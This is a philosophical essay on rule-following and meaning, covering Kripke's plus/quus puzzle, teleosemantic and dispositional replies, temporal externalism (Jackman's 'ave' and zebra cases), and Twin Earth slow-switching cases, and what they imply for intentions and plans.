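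Suppose that no male in history ever met a female whose image crossed his eye clockwise at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. A "quoverfly" rule, which is the same except that the fly does nothing in that range, would fit every successful chase so far. Millikan denies that the fly has the purpose of following this rule. Its ancestors succeeded because they turned as the plain formula requires, and the exception contributed nothing. Similarly, a red coat lined with fur keeps its owner warm because it is lined with fur, not because it is red and lined with fur.

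She then supposes that hoverflies do have a blind spot for those speeds. Their dispositions now match the quoverfly rule exactly, but staying still at those speeds never helped any ancestor to breed, so their purpose is still to follow the plain formula. This result is impressive because it provides a standard that all normal members of a species may fail to meet, which dispositions could not provide.

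No human ancestor bred more successfully by adding 68 and 57, so Millikan needs a way to get new purposes from old ones. Rats avoid whatever they ate before falling ill, so a rat that falls ill after eating soap acquires the purpose of avoiding the taste of soap, even if no rat has ever been ill after eating soap before. She thinks general mechanisms for forming concepts, together with ordinary arithmetic lessons, gave the woman the purpose of adding in the same way. She leaves it to psychologists to say what these mechanisms are. That is a large gap, because the sceptic asked which rule the lessons taught. She also concedes that her treatment of the quoverfly rule assumes a real difference between natural properties and artificial ones like grue, so she relies on a distinction much like Lewis's at the decisive point.

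A biological purpose also need not be a justifying reason. Millikan describes a rat that has learned to avoid corn and will starve unless it eats some. Eating the corn would go against the rat's purpose, but it is what the rat has most reason to do. Kripke asked what makes 125 the answer the woman should give, and the fact that she has the purpose of giving it may not be enough to show that she should.

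### Going on correctly, alone or in company

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Millikan and Kripke agree that we mean plus because of something outside us. Millikan looks to evolution, and Kripke looks to other people. Kripke's solution begins by granting the sceptic that no fact about the woman makes her mean addition. He then asks when we are entitled to say that she does, and what we gain by saying it. We say that a child means addition when her answers match ours often enough and none is as bizarre as 5. From then on we trust her to count out change. We could not say that a person considered entirely alone meant anything. Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, notes that this makes Wittgenstein's attack on the idea of a private language a direct corollary of his remarks on rules.

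Kripke does not say that the right answer is whatever most people would say. That would bring back the dispositional theory with a crowd in place of the woman, and crowds are also finite and make mistakes. But without that claim, his solution explains only our practice of calling people adders. It does not give the woman a past meaning with which today's answer could agree or fail to agree. Millikan makes a related complaint. She argues that speaking falsely is like moving the other straws in jackstraws, a game in which players try to lift one straw from a pile without disturbing the rest. A player can break with the community by playing a different game, but whether she moved the other straws does not depend on what the community thinks.

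Ginsborg looks for a middle way between reducing meaning to dispositions and treating it as a basic state. She describes a child who has learned to count by twos as children learn to count by ones, by copying others and being corrected. The child has never heard of adding two. She gets to 40, says 42, and is puzzled when someone suggests 43. She may be unable to say why 42 is right, but to her it fits what came before. Ginsborg holds that the child takes her answer to be appropriate without consulting a rule, and calls this "primitive normativity". A parrot can learn to say "green" when it sees green things, but on Ginsborg's view it does not take its squawk to be appropriate.

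She then uses it to explain meaning. The woman means addition if she is disposed to give sums and to regard each one, as she gives it, as appropriate given her earlier answers. If she forgets to carry and says 115, her answer is a mistake because she has failed to do what she is disposed to regard as appropriate.

Ginsborg thinks that 125 fits the woman's earlier answers whatever she meant by them. If she meant quus, 5 would be correct by her own meaning, but it would still not be the appropriate way to continue from 2 + 3 = 5 and 7 + 5 = 12. So a person's past answers can make a new answer appropriate even if the person never intended to give it.

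Many readers will wonder what entitles the child to say that 42 fits and 43 does not. Another child, raised on the same examples, might feel just as sure of 43. Ginsborg answers that we have the intuition that 42 is right, and that the possibility of a rival intuition does not weaken it. This is honest, but it requires the sceptic to accept what he was questioning. *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* (2019) raises two other objections, that her answer to the problem of finite dispositions is inadequate and that her account wrongly denies that a speaker's understanding of a word guides her use of it. The second seems right, at least for adults. Someone adding a long column of figures carries the one because she knows what she is trying to work out, not just because the total feels fitting.

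### Meaning that takes time

Reinikainen argues instead that the puzzle defeats only theories on which a word has a meaning only if something already settles, for every logically possible case, whether the word applies. He calls this "absolute determinacy". No finite person could be in a state that settled every case, and adding instructions starts the regress. Since our words plainly do mean things, he concludes that their meanings were never absolutely determinate.

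He then suggests we ask what makes it right to count this new object along with the ones we have called tables so far, instead of looking for a general fact that ties "table" to all possible tables. Training, biology, present purposes and other people's reactions may settle that when the case comes up, and until then it may be open. On this view, meanings have histories, in that use fixes them bit by bit, but Reinikainen denies that later use changes what a word meant before.

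This is persuasive for "table" and for "looking after the orchard", where it is easy to believe nobody had settled whether digging up the old trees would count. It is much harder to accept for "plus". If the meaning of the woman's word was unsettled for 68 and 57 until someone asked her, then a community that began answering 5 would not have made a mistake. Reinikainen rejects the extreme view that we could extend our words in any way at all, but he does not say how much was settled in advance.

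His premises also allow the more modest conclusion that a meaning can settle this case without settling every possible one. Perhaps the woman's training, her dispositions and the simplicity of addition were enough to rule out 5, though nothing about her determines what she meant for numbers too large for any brain to hold. Someone who thinks that content depends only on present structure could accept this too. The puzzle is therefore a good argument against absolute determinacy, but a weaker one for the claim that meaning needs a history.

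### Carrying out yesterday's intention

The puzzle matters for action because people act on decisions they have already made. Suppose Joan decided yesterday to pay the nursery for every tree in two deliveries, one of 68 apple trees and one of 57 pear trees. If nothing about her made that a decision about the sum, then neither paying for 125 trees nor paying for five would carry it out, because she would remember only a form of words and have no intention that she could keep or fail to keep. The same problem arises for her promise to her father. Thirty winters of pruning fit a promise to look after the orchard, but they fit equally well a promise to look after it for thirty winters and then let it go wild.

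So yesterday's decision can give Joan a reason this morning only if it settled, at least roughly, what would count as carrying it out. It is enough if the decision ruled out paying for five trees, even if it left open whether she should pay for one that arrived dead.

Settling what would count as success doesn't give the adder a reason to succeed. Ginsborg points out that if someone adopts a rule today and does something else tomorrow, she will have departed from the rule, but it doesn't follow that she ought to have kept to it, since she may have changed her mind. Likewise, meaning addition by "plus" today doesn't oblige anyone to mean it tomorrow.

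Some philosophers have nevertheless held that meaning alone implies what people ought to do. The best-known argument is in Paul Boghossian's *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989). If "green" means green, it is correct to apply the word to green things and incorrect to apply it to others. Boghossian took this to imply a set of truths about how the speaker should behave. The conclusion has to be stated carefully, since nobody could have a duty to call every green thing green. Daniel Whiting, who defends the argument, suggests that a speaker *may* apply the word to a thing if and only if the thing is green.

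Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss accept the premise but deny that anything follows about what speakers ought to do. In their view, "correct" only sorts uses of a word into two groups, such as the true and the false. Someone who calls a red door green, perhaps lying to protect a friend, has said something false but has not thereby broken a rule of meaning. Whiting replies that other duties can outweigh a duty of meaning, as they can outweigh a promise. Hattiangadi answers with a speaker who does not care whether what she says is true, and whose listeners do not care either. A duty should hold even for people who do not care about it, and Hattiangadi finds no such duty in this case. Whiting thinks there is still a violation, though a trivial one.

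Critics explain why meaning seems to create obligations by pointing to what speakers want. Joan should use "pear" for pears if she wants the nursery to understand her order, just as she should check the weather if she wants to stay dry, and nobody thinks that rain in itself creates obligations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Glüer and Wikforss helped to write, challenges defenders to show that a theory of meaning needs the stronger notion of correctness. That seems a fair demand, and appealing to the ordinary meaning of "correct" does not meet it, because people use the word in both ways. Boghossian himself later had doubts, and Ginsborg lists a 2003 paper of his among the challenges to the view.

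If the critics are right, Kripke's third objection to dispositions is much weaker, since there may be no "should" in meaning for a theory to explain. The objection from mistakes still stands, because a theory must allow that 115 is the wrong answer, whether or not anyone ought to give the right one.

Joan does have an obligation to her father, but she has it because she made him a promise. The meaning of her words determines only what she would have to do to keep that promise.

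## The word whose meaning is settled by later use

Few people doubt that the adder should answer 125, whatever makes that so. But some words seem to allow two good ways of applying them to new cases, and speakers who took either one would feel they were using the word as before. In "Predicate Meets Property" (1982), Mark Wilson imagined the Druids, an isolated tribe whose language is much like an older form of English. On their island, all birds can fly and nothing else does. A plane passes overhead, and the Druids call it a great silver bird. In a second version, the plane crashes in a remote part of the island and the Druids find it months later. As Reinikainen retells it, they call it "a great silver house", and only later learn from the outsiders that some houses can fly.

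Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, adapts the case to explain why the first meeting matters so much. His islander, Edwin, believes that only "aves" can fly and that all aves are alive. Planes force him to give up one of these beliefs. If he first sees a plane in the air, he calls it an ave because it is flying, and when it lands he concludes that some aves are not alive. If he first sees one on the ground, he decides it is not an ave because it isn't alive, and when it takes off he concludes that other things can fly too. Either way, he thinks that he has learned something about the world and that he has always meant the same thing by "ave".

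In a similar case, zoologists introduced the name "Grant's zebra" around 1820 for a zebra found in Kenya, and a few years later "Chapman's zebra" for a different-looking one in what is now Zimbabwe. They then found that the two interbreed near the Zambezi and belong to one species. If they had explored the Zambezi first, Jackman argues, they would probably have said that Grant's zebra ranges over most of East Africa and changes gradually towards the south. The Kenyan zebras have striped feet, but those in Zimbabwe do not. So he thinks that "Grant's zebra has striped feet", said in 1820, was true, but would have been false if the explorers had taken a different route.

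This is temporal externalism, the view that what a word or thought means at a time can depend partly on how people use the word later. Wilson did not draw this conclusion from his own example. He held that anyone interpreting a community should rely only on what its practice at the time supports.

### The argument from how we report past speech

Jackman (2020), in *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, gives the argument its clearest form, using the example of gold. Before modern chemistry, platinum passed the standard tests for gold. When eighteenth-century chemists learned to tell them apart, very little of the supposed gold was platinum, so they counted platinum as something people had mistaken for gold. The huge platinum deposits of South Africa's Bushveld came to light only in the 1920s. If that platinum had entered circulation before the chemists had their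 tests, they might have said that there were two kinds of gold, just as there are two kinds of jade. Yet we say without hesitation that people in the seventeenth century were talking about gold. The argument then runs:

1. We often ascribe to past speakers more determinate meanings than their use of a word up to then could fix.
2. Many of these ascriptions are correct.
3. So a word can have a meaning at a time that its use up to that time does not fix.
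4. So either later use helps to fix the meaning, or meaning does not rest on use.

Gary Ebbs accepts the ascriptions and concludes that meaning does not rest on use. However long people use a word, they may still meet something new that they could reasonably either apply it to or not, so even future use would never make its meaning fully determinate. Jackman grants that such choices may never end, but says our commitment to determinate meanings is more like a promise than a prediction. When he tells his wife that he will pick up some milk, he is committing himself to doing it. Similarly, judges commit to deciding every case brought to them, including those no lawmaker foresaw, and they treat their decisions as what the law meant all along. This explains why people talk as if their words had determinate meanings, but it does not show that a question had an answer before anyone settled it.

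The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Jackman defends only against philosophers who already accept the arguments of Kripke, Putnam and Burge. They agree that what a speaker means by a word can depend on how other people use it, including how they used it in the past, because she shares a practice with them. Jackman argues that it would be arbitrary to treat this practice as ending with her latest utterance, since she will soon make another and count the earlier one as part of the same practice.

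A structural theorist will reject this starting point. A defender of teleosemantics also has a principled reason to count the past but not the future, because the past matters to content by explaining why the speaker has her current states, and nothing later can explain that. Jackman replies that if only the causes of someone's use counted, much social and past use would be irrelevant too. This is a fair point against Burge, who holds that a speaker's meaning can depend on experts she has never met. It has less force against Kripke, because the speakers in his chains actually passed the name on to her.

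### Which later uses count

Jackman holds that later use settles what a word meant earlier only if the later use belongs to an equilibrium that was accessible to the earlier speakers. An equilibrium is a consistent set of beliefs and applications of the word. It is accessible if it preserves enough of the speakers' firmly held beliefs and applications and no rival preserves significantly more. Edwin had two accessible equilibria. In one, "ave" meant bird, and in the other it meant flying thing. By contrast, "girl" once applied to boys as well, and its present use was not accessible from the old one. So the word's meaning changed, and earlier speakers who called a boy a girl made no mistake.

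The reasons a word's use changes matter too. Jackman (2005), in *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, contrasts "zipper" with "fish". "Zipper" began as a brand name and became a general term because the brand was so successful that people gradually forgot such fasteners had any other name. But people stopped applying "fish" to whales because whales turned out to be more like mammals. Only changes of the second kind, which make speakers' beliefs more consistent with each other and with what they have learned, can help determine what they meant before.

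If only one equilibrium was accessible, later speakers can at most discover it, which is correction. If they move to one that was not accessible, the content changes. Later use retroactively fixes the content only if several equilibria were accessible and speakers then settled on one. An investigator who knew everything up to the day before the plane arrived could have told Edwin that his word did not apply to fish, but not whether it applied to planes.

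It may still seem contradictory to say that what Edwin saw in 1998 made it the case that he meant bird in 1987. If he already meant bird, there was nothing left to do. Jackman answers that meaning is relative to a whole history, including the future, and that something is settled at a moment only if it holds in every possible history running through that moment. Different histories were possible in 1987, so nothing yet settled that Edwin meant bird. But relative to the history that actually followed, he did mean it. Similarly, someone who said in 1995 that Clinton would be re-elected spoke truly, although nothing had settled the election. (If determinism is true, only one history was ever possible, and what Edwin meant was settled all along.)

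This removes the contradiction, but the comparison with elections supports less than Jackman needs. Everyone knew in 1995 what the claim about Clinton meant, and only its truth depended on the future. Jackman extends this dependence to what a speaker claims. Nuel Belnap and Mitchell Green, whose account of branching histories he borrows, hold that the content of an assertion does not depend on what happens afterwards.

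### What gives later speakers a say

Jackman holds that a word means whatever would make as many of its speakers' commitments true as possible, counting past, present and future use together. On this view, even a use that speakers never abandon can be mistaken. Other temporal externalists also think later speakers help determine a word's meaning, but for different reasons.

J. M. Collins applied the view in 2006 to words for natural kinds, such as "water", to explain how people who knew no chemistry could refer to one substance rather than another that looked the same. Iikawa and Sasaki develop this idea in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*. They point out that naming a tiger in front of you does not settle which kind you have named, since it is also a mammal and an animal. On their account, a later theory can settle which kind was named if it shares some of the earlier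 speakers' descriptions and explains why those descriptions hold. For example, Lavoisier's word referred to oxygen, even though he wrongly believed that oxygen was the source of all acids, because he and modern chemists agree about some of the ways to produce it and modern chemistry explains why those methods work.

Alessandra Tanesini bases the view on norms. She thinks that when we say what the Druids meant by "bird", we are partly holding them to a standard we share with them, and that later speakers can make such a standard apply retroactively. Reinikainen objects that she also treats the norms as fully determinate, which brings back Kripke's puzzle about how finite speakers could be subject to one such norm rather than another.

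Haukioja (2020), in *Semantic burden-shifting and temporal externalism*, looks instead to the speaker's dispositions. On his view, later use can help determine what her word means if she is disposed to re-evaluate her earlier use when she learns how others came to use it. He argues that this can be true of some words for natural kinds and some proper names. The view is modest, and it is the easiest for a structural theorist to accept because the speaker's present make-up determines whether later use matters. However, it is difficult to test. Reinikainen imagines someone travelling back to tell John Locke how people would later use "gold". If Locke agreed to change his use, we would need to know whether he had been disposed to do so all along or had acquired the disposition from the visit.

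### Accident and ordinary practice

Keith Donnellan called this kind of view "outrageously bizarre". The view makes the meaning of a zoologist's words in 1820 depend on his successors' route through Africa. If Edwin's neighbour relied on him for the meaning of "ave" and died before the first plane arrived, events after the neighbour's death would determine what the neighbour had been talking about. In *Temporal Externalism, Normativity and Use*, Jackman considers two groups of aliens who might have visited Earth in 1600. One would have translated "gold" as gold, and the other as gold or platinum. Whichever group came first could have made its translation correct by merging its language with ours.

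A temporal externalist can reply that accidents matter on other externalist theories too. Putnam's Earthling refers to H2O because he happened to grow up on Earth. But that accident brought him into contact with H2O, whereas the neighbour never had anything to do with planes. Temporal externalism is also sensitive to accidents unrelated to the facts about birds or planes. Suppose the islanders split into two communities, and one comes to use "ave" for birds and the other for flying things. Jackman says that in that case their ancestors meant nothing determinate by it. So whether Edwin's word had a determinate meaning in 1987 could depend on whether some of his descendants moved away.

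Jessica Brown argued in 2000 that temporal externalism does not fit how people assess what they say. She imagined linguists in 1820 with good evidence that "Grant's zebra" would come to cover several different-looking kinds of zebra. Zoologists would have taken this as a forecast that the word's meaning would change, not as evidence that they were wrong about the zebras' feet. Jackman replies that linguists mostly predict changes like the one in "zipper", which he never claimed could affect past meanings. He adds that people's opinions about what meaning depends on are a poor guide to how they interpret each other. If he learned that scientists would stop calling a certain substance a protein in three years, he would suspect that it wasn't one now.

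That seems right, but most people would react this way because they would assume the scientists had discovered something that was already true. Their reaction is therefore evidence that we expect to be corrected, not that we let the future decide what we mean. A better test would be to tell Edwin about both ways he might first meet a plane. He would probably say that nothing he had meant so far decided between them. Jackman admits that the line between a change of meaning and a change of belief may not be sharp, and refers to a discussion of this by Tom Stoneham, who defended something like temporal externalism in 2003, though perhaps without endorsing it.

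### Was the word merely indeterminate?

Wilson suggested a simpler account, which draws on Hartry Field's idea of partial reference. Before the planes came, "ave" partly referred to birds and partly to flying things. A sentence was true if it was true on both readings, false if it was false on both, and otherwise neither. So "Some aves are tasty" was true, "Aves are found only on this island" was false, and "All aves lay eggs" was neither. When Edwin encountered a plane, the word's content became more definite.

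Jackman concedes that there may be no conclusive reason to prefer his own view. He objects that partial reference makes the meanings of words less stable than we suppose, and that it treats Edwin like someone who is simply confused. A man who unknowingly uses "Peter" for a pair of twins has confused two people, whereas the use of Edwin's word could simply develop in more than one way. Field's account could mark this real difference by adding that further use can resolve one case more naturally than the other. Iikawa and Sasaki have a stronger objection. Putnam holds that if a sixteenth-century Earthling had pointed at XYZ and said "this is water", he would have said something false. Under partial reference, his statement would be neither true nor false. Anyone who shares Putnam's intuition has a reason to look for a more determinate reference for "water", but few people have a similar intuition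 about "ave".

Reinikainen, who leans towards Wilson's account, holds that a word's meaning can depend on its past use but not on its later use. He accuses temporal externalists of wrongly inferring a claim about meaning from one about knowledge, since we may understand the Druids better than they understood themselves without helping to determine what they meant. He also argues that if later speakers can settle an earlier meaning, they must also be able to try and fail, and that earlier speakers are not around to object.

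Iikawa and Sasaki reply that later speakers can fail to fix a word's meaning if their theory is false or too vague to pick out a single kind, or if they are wrong about what earlier speakers believed. If Lavoisier never performed the experiment that chemists credit him with, they may be mistaken in reading their own concept into his word. Jackman's limit adds another way to fail, since nobody today can make it true that earlier speakers used "girl" only for females. Reinikainen wants a standard that does not depend on anyone's attitudes, but it is unclear why success in fixing a meaning should require one.

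His other objection is harder to meet. In an example from Wittgenstein, someone asks a friend to show the children a game. The friend teaches them to gamble with dice, and the person who asked protests that she didn't mean that sort of game. Reinikainen asks what it would add to our explanation to say that the discussion that followed helped determine what she had meant. Iikawa and Sasaki answer that we need later theories to judge whether past speakers referred to anything. But this answer assumes that those speakers' words referred determinately, which Reinikainen doubts.

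### The reason the islander acted on

Suppose that years before any plane came, an islander was about to throw a stone at something on a branch but put the stone down. His motivating reason was that he had promised his mother never to harm an ave and this was one. If temporal externalism is true, later events helped determine whether that reason was about birds or flying things. But on Davidson's account, his belief and attitude caused him to put the stone down, and everything that caused that action had already happened.

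A defender can say that the state that moved the islander's arm was there at the time, and that later events only made a certain description of it true, without causing anything in the past. Jackman points out that we often describe things by their effects, as when we call a jump fatal. If John's lottery number comes up five days after he buys his ticket, then he bought the winning ticket. This fits Davidson's view that a single event can have many descriptions.

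However, the fact that John's ticket was the winning one does not explain why he bought it. Similarly, if only a later event made the islander's belief about birds rather than flying things, the fact that it was about birds does not seem to explain why he put the stone down. Jackman replies that other kinds of externalism face the same problem and that any solution for them will work here too. But at least one solution, Dretske's, will not. Dretske argues that content fixed by the past can play a causal role because learning shaped the animal, but an event after the islander put the stone down could not have shaped him to do it.

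Jackman also claims that his view explains new behaviour. On this view, Edwin calls the first plane he sees in the sky an "ave" because he means "flying thing" by the word. But this use of the word is part of what settles that he means "flying thing". If the plane had been on the ground, the same man with the same beliefs would have refused to call it an "ave". He saw the plane flying and believed that all flying things were aves, which can explain why he called it one.

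A more promising reply is that only the settled part of the content explained the islander's act. The thing on the branch was an ave on either reading, just as "Grant's zebra has stripes" was already settled as true in 1820. The birds on the island were exactly the flying things there, so nothing he did before the planes came could keep the promise on one reading and break it on the other. This reply makes temporal externalism compatible with Davidson's account, but anyone who gives it concedes that the part of the reason that caused his act was fixed by the time he acted.

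The unsettled part of the word's meaning matters once there is a plane. Suppose the islander finds one on the beach, decides that it is not an ave and throws a stone at it. The others saw it fly in, and the whole community comes to use "ave" for flying things. On Reinikainen's view, the promise had left this case open, while on Jackman's, the islander acted on a false belief and broke his promise. Joan may also have failed for years to keep her promise without knowing it, by neglecting the walled plot, but she could have learned this from her father's letter, whereas nobody could have told the islander, when he threw the stone, that he was breaking his word.

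## The traveller whose thoughts change unnoticed

Nobody could have told the islander what he had promised, because the events that would settle it lay in the future. A thinker can also lose track of what she means because of something that has already happened to her. Suppose someone carries Helen, asleep, from Earth to Twin Earth, where XYZ takes the place of water. She wakes in a bedroom just like her own and goes on with her life. Like the Earthling flown there in his sleep, she is wrong the first time she points to a glass of XYZ and says "That's water". But she stays for years, drinking XYZ, washing in it, and discussing it with neighbours who have never used "water" for anything else. Gibbons (1996), in *Externalism and Knowledge of Content*, gives the usual verdict that she eventually acquires a concept of XYZ, "twin water". She is then right when she points to a glass of it and says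 "That's water".

Tyler Burge described such cases in 1988, and philosophers call them "slow switching" because the content changes some time after the move. Externalists think a native of Twin Earth means XYZ by "water" because of the liquid she deals with and the people she talks to. After twenty years there, Helen has dealt with the same liquid and the same people, so they predict that she will come to mean XYZ too. It would be odd if she were still mistaken every time she asked for a glass of water. She may always have intended to use the word as she did on Earth, but the sailors and mapmakers who moved the name "Madagascar" to an island may also have intended to keep its earlier use, and its reference still changed.

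Nothing in Helen's experience marks the change. XYZ looks and tastes like water, and her thoughts about it come with the same words and images as before. Burge imagined someone who is told, after decades of being switched between Earth and Twin Earth, that the switches took place. *Time, Thought, and Vulnerability* (Faria, 2021) quotes a passage in which Burge accepts that this person could not pick out the periods on Twin Earth by comparing her thoughts.

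### What she knows of her own thoughts

Burge denied that this stops Helen from knowing what she is thinking now. When she thinks "I am thinking that this glass is full of water", her thought about herself contains her thought about the glass, so both concern the same liquid. Gibbons reaches a similar result by arguing that a conscious thought causes a belief that one is having it and passes its content on to that belief. He contrasts this with seeing a duck on a pond that also has lifelike decoys. You would have taken a decoy for a duck, so you don't know that you are looking at a duck even when you are. Helen, however, is not right by accident, because if she had been thinking about twin water, she would have correctly believed that she was.

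In 1989 Paul Boghossian objected that such knowledge is too easily lost. Suppose we tell Helen about the switch but not when it happened, and ask whether she was thinking about water or twin water on a certain day last year. She cannot say, yet if she has forgotten nothing, she should still know whatever she knew then. Boghossian concluded that she did not know then either. Gibbons replies that people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything, because a change in their concepts can leave them unable to think what they used to know. Burge also allows, as Faria notes, that discovering a switch may leave someone unable to recover an earlier thought.

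This reply seems to block Boghossian's argument, but it does little to reassure someone with a plan. Helen can know exactly what she intends today without being able to tell whether it is what she decided years ago.

### A fallacy nobody could notice

Boghossian's 1992 argument concerns reasoning. Peter is an opera fan who once saw Luciano Pavarotti swimming in Lake Taupo. He then undergoes a slow switch, and for years he reads interviews with Twin Pavarotti and buys his albums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* sets out what Peter goes on to infer:

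1. Pavarotti has swum in Lake Taupo.
2. Yesterday's singer was Pavarotti.
3. So yesterday's singer has swum in Lake Taupo.

Peter's memory of the lake is about the singer on Earth, and his belief about yesterday is about the singer on Twin Earth. Both premises are true but the conclusion is false, because "Pavarotti" refers to a different singer in each premise. Someone who confuses the two senses of "bank" makes the same kind of mistake, but she can find it by thinking harder. Peter would instead have to investigate his surroundings and his past, and Faria points out that it is unclear what he could look for, since the planets in the story are alike in every other way.

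Names are an easy case, because few people expect reflection alone to reveal who a name refers to. In *The transparency of mental content revisited*, Boghossian (2010) explains that he wanted to make the same point about general concepts. Peter might remember that there was water in a lake on Earth, see "water" in the lake in front of him, and conclude that there is water in both.

In *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content*, Boghossian describes the result as a conflict between three claims: a rational person can avoid simple fallacies by reflection alone, Peter cannot avoid this one, and Peter is fully rational. He originally concluded that externalism is false, because it makes Peter unable to avoid the fallacy. He is reluctant to give up the claim about rational people because it distinguishes lacking information from reasoning badly with it. If someone secretly removed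 your brain last night and is now feeding it false experiences, you have many false beliefs, but you would be irrational to believe in the theft without evidence. Peter also seems only to lack information, yet externalism implies that his reasoning is fallacious.

The problem can also arise without space travel. Burge argues that a speaker's words can get their meaning from the experts in her community. If he is right, Boghossian notes, people who move between communities with different usage will acquire such pairs of concepts all the time.

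### Where Peter goes wrong

Burge replies that Peter doesn't equivocate, because memory preserves content when we reason. On his view, the memory carries its content into the present, much as "he" takes its reference from a name earlier in the sentence, so Peter need not work out whom his old thought concerned. When Peter then thinks that yesterday's singer is Pavarotti, he reuses the concept from his memory. The argument is valid, but its second premise is false, since the singer he heard was never in the lake. Stephen Schiffer had proposed this sort of answer in 1992.

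This reply places Peter's error in his belief about who was singing, which is where most people would look for it. But it seems to make the content of his argument depend on which premise he happens to think of first, an objection Boghossian takes from Jessica Brown. Faria adds that memory depends on causal processes that can fail. He compares remembering, as Burge describes it, to a blind man taking a marble from a box of marbles that differ only in colour, who has hold of one but can't tell which. *Memory, anaphora, and content preservation* (2002) sides with Burge against critics who hold that memory reconstructs the past, though it accepts that his defenders need to supply a mechanism.

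Michael Tye argued in 1998 that Peter never has both concepts, because each switch replaces the old one. On this view, Peter's memory of the swim becomes a false memory of Twin Pavarotti. Peter Ludlow accepts this kind of result because he thinks memory is meant to inform us about the past in terms of our present surroundings, not to record old contents. Faria doubts that this should be called remembering. Gibbons makes the simpler objection that although contact with a new substance can easily give someone a concept, it is not obvious how it could take one away.

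Gibbons thinks both contents remain, and he supports this with an example from Earth. You have two cousins called Vinnie, one on each side of the family, who look alike, and you think they are one man. At dinner with your mother's relatives, you remember the Vinnie on that side dancing at a wedding and remark that Vinnie can dance. A week later, with your father's relatives, you remember the other Vinnie dancing at a party and make the same remark. The two beliefs play the same part in your thinking, but they are very plausibly about different men because different memories produced them. If so, what is stored in the mind can keep the content its history gave it even when the thinker can't tell it apart from something similar. This is the best argument that Helen still has her old concept of water. It also means that nothing prevents Peter's fallacy unless Burge is right about how memory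 works within an argument.

Boghossian suggested in 1992 that we also need narrow content, a kind of content that doesn't switch. Peter's behaviour makes sense from his own point of view, and describing his thoughts in terms of narrow content would capture this. His reasoning would be valid at that level. But narrow content alone does not pick out either singer, so it cannot determine whether Peter's belief about the swim is true.

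Schiffer also thinks that Peter is justified in his conclusion, however the question of content is settled. Peter's reasoning has a form that would have been valid if not for facts about his surroundings that he could not detect, so the fault isn't in his logic. Some philosophers have tried to make this precise by giving Peter a hidden premise, that the man in the lake and the singer are the same person. Boghossian, discussing the version about water, answers that someone in Peter's position couldn't think such a premise on purpose, because he doesn't know that he has two concepts and would take himself to be thinking that water is water. The hidden premise also leads to a regress like the one in Carroll's story of the tortoise. If Peter needs a premise to guarantee that his two uses of a name match, he needs another to guarantee that the name in the new premise matches the name in the old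 ones. At some point a reasoner has to rely on two thoughts being about the same thing without adding a premise to guarantee it.

Faria concludes that reasoning well is partly a matter of luck. He describes petting a friendly golden retriever in a neighbour's yard and, days later, seeing what he takes to be the same dog racing around. He infers that some dog nearby is both friendly and restless. But the neighbour breeds retrievers, and Faria had seen two different dogs. He could have found this out by asking, so his ignorance may be inexcusable in a way that Peter's is not. On Faria's view, Peter reasons badly, but through no fault of his own. Mark Sainsbury and Tye, in a 2012 book, instead call Peter rational and deny that rational people can always avoid simple fallacies by reflection.

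Schiffer seems right that nobody should blame Peter. But to know whether someone did what they decided to do, we need to know what their decision was about, and we can't infer that from their being blameless.

### Water for an uncle

Suppose that before the switch Helen's uncle, who lived at the top of a hill, used to carry his water up from a well. Helen decided that when he grew too old for this, she would bring him water. Whoever moved her to Twin Earth moved him the same night, so he is still her uncle. Years later, when he can no longer manage the hill, she fills a jug with XYZ and sets off. Her reasoning resembles Peter's:

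1. I am going to bring my uncle water.
2. The liquid in this jug is water.
3. So I will take him this jug.

If memory works as Burge thinks, Helen's old intention keeps its content and passes it on to her belief about the jug. She still intends to bring H2O and falsely believes that she has some. She acts for the reason she had on Earth, but she fails to carry out her intention, like someone who picks up a bottle of vinegar by mistake. Brown's worry about the order of the premises is less troubling here, since Helen is looking at the jug only because she has already set out to bring water. But if she had noticed the jug first and then remembered her decision, Burge would have to explain why her belief about the jug should still take on the old content.

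If both contents remain but memory doesn't bring them into line, Helen intends to bring H2O and correctly believes that the jug contains XYZ, though she would use the word "water" for both. On Davidson's account, the attitude and the belief that make up a reason have to concern the same kind of action. Helen's do not, so they give her no such reason, even though they cause her to go up the hill just as a real reason would. Most people would find it hard to believe that she isn't acting for a reason, which counts in favour of Burge's rule or else against the claim that she has two concepts.

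Gibbons points to a way of avoiding this result. He holds that behaviour gets its content from the beliefs, desires and intentions that cause it, which is why someone can look for the Fountain of Youth even though it does not exist. If Helen acts on the intention she stored on Earth, she is trying to bring H2O, and she fails. If she acts instead on a new wish to give her uncle the local liquid, she succeeds, but she does so for a new reason and her old intention remains unfulfilled. She could not tell which was happening. Gibbons also says that when a state comes partly from memory and partly from current information, both help to determine its content. Her decision to take this particular jug is probably such a state, so its content may not come wholly from either planet.

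On Tye's view, Helen's intention now concerns XYZ, so she carries out the intention she has. But she never decided to bring XYZ, and she has neither abandoned nor fulfilled her original intention. Her reason has changed without any new thinking on her part, and if Ludlow is right about memory, she will seem to remember deciding to bring XYZ.

A theorist who relies on narrow content can say that Helen acts for the same reason throughout, in the sense that explains why she fills the jug. Whether she carries out her intention depends on which surroundings we use to determine what would satisfy it. She fails if we use the surroundings in which she made the decision and succeeds if we use those in which she acts. Narrow content does not determine which to use. Schiffer's point about justification applies to Helen whichever view is right, since she has neither broken her resolution through weakness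 nor chosen the means carelessly.

### Keeping to a plan

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) is the best-known account of how a decision guides later action. Bratman argued that an intention is more than a desire together with a belief. It settles a question, so the agent doesn't have to keep deliberating, and it tends to stay settled unless she has cause to reopen it. Intentions also belong to plans, which are usually incomplete at first. Helen decided to bring water without deciding on a day or a container, so her plan required her to work out those details in time and to avoid making conflicting plans.

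A plan like this can continue as it gains content, because people fill in the details as they go. Helen didn't drop her plan when she settled on Tuesday and the blue jug. Her plan continues as long as the later steps are ways of doing what she originally decided to do, or she at least takes them to be. On Burge's view, Helen meets the weaker condition, so she is still following her plan, though she is misinformed about the jug. On Tye's view, the standard her steps have to meet has changed. Yet her intention still plays every role Bratman gave intentions. She hasn't reconsidered it, she has worked out the means, and she has kept Tuesday free. So an intention can be completely stable and still no longer be an intention to do what the agent decided to do.

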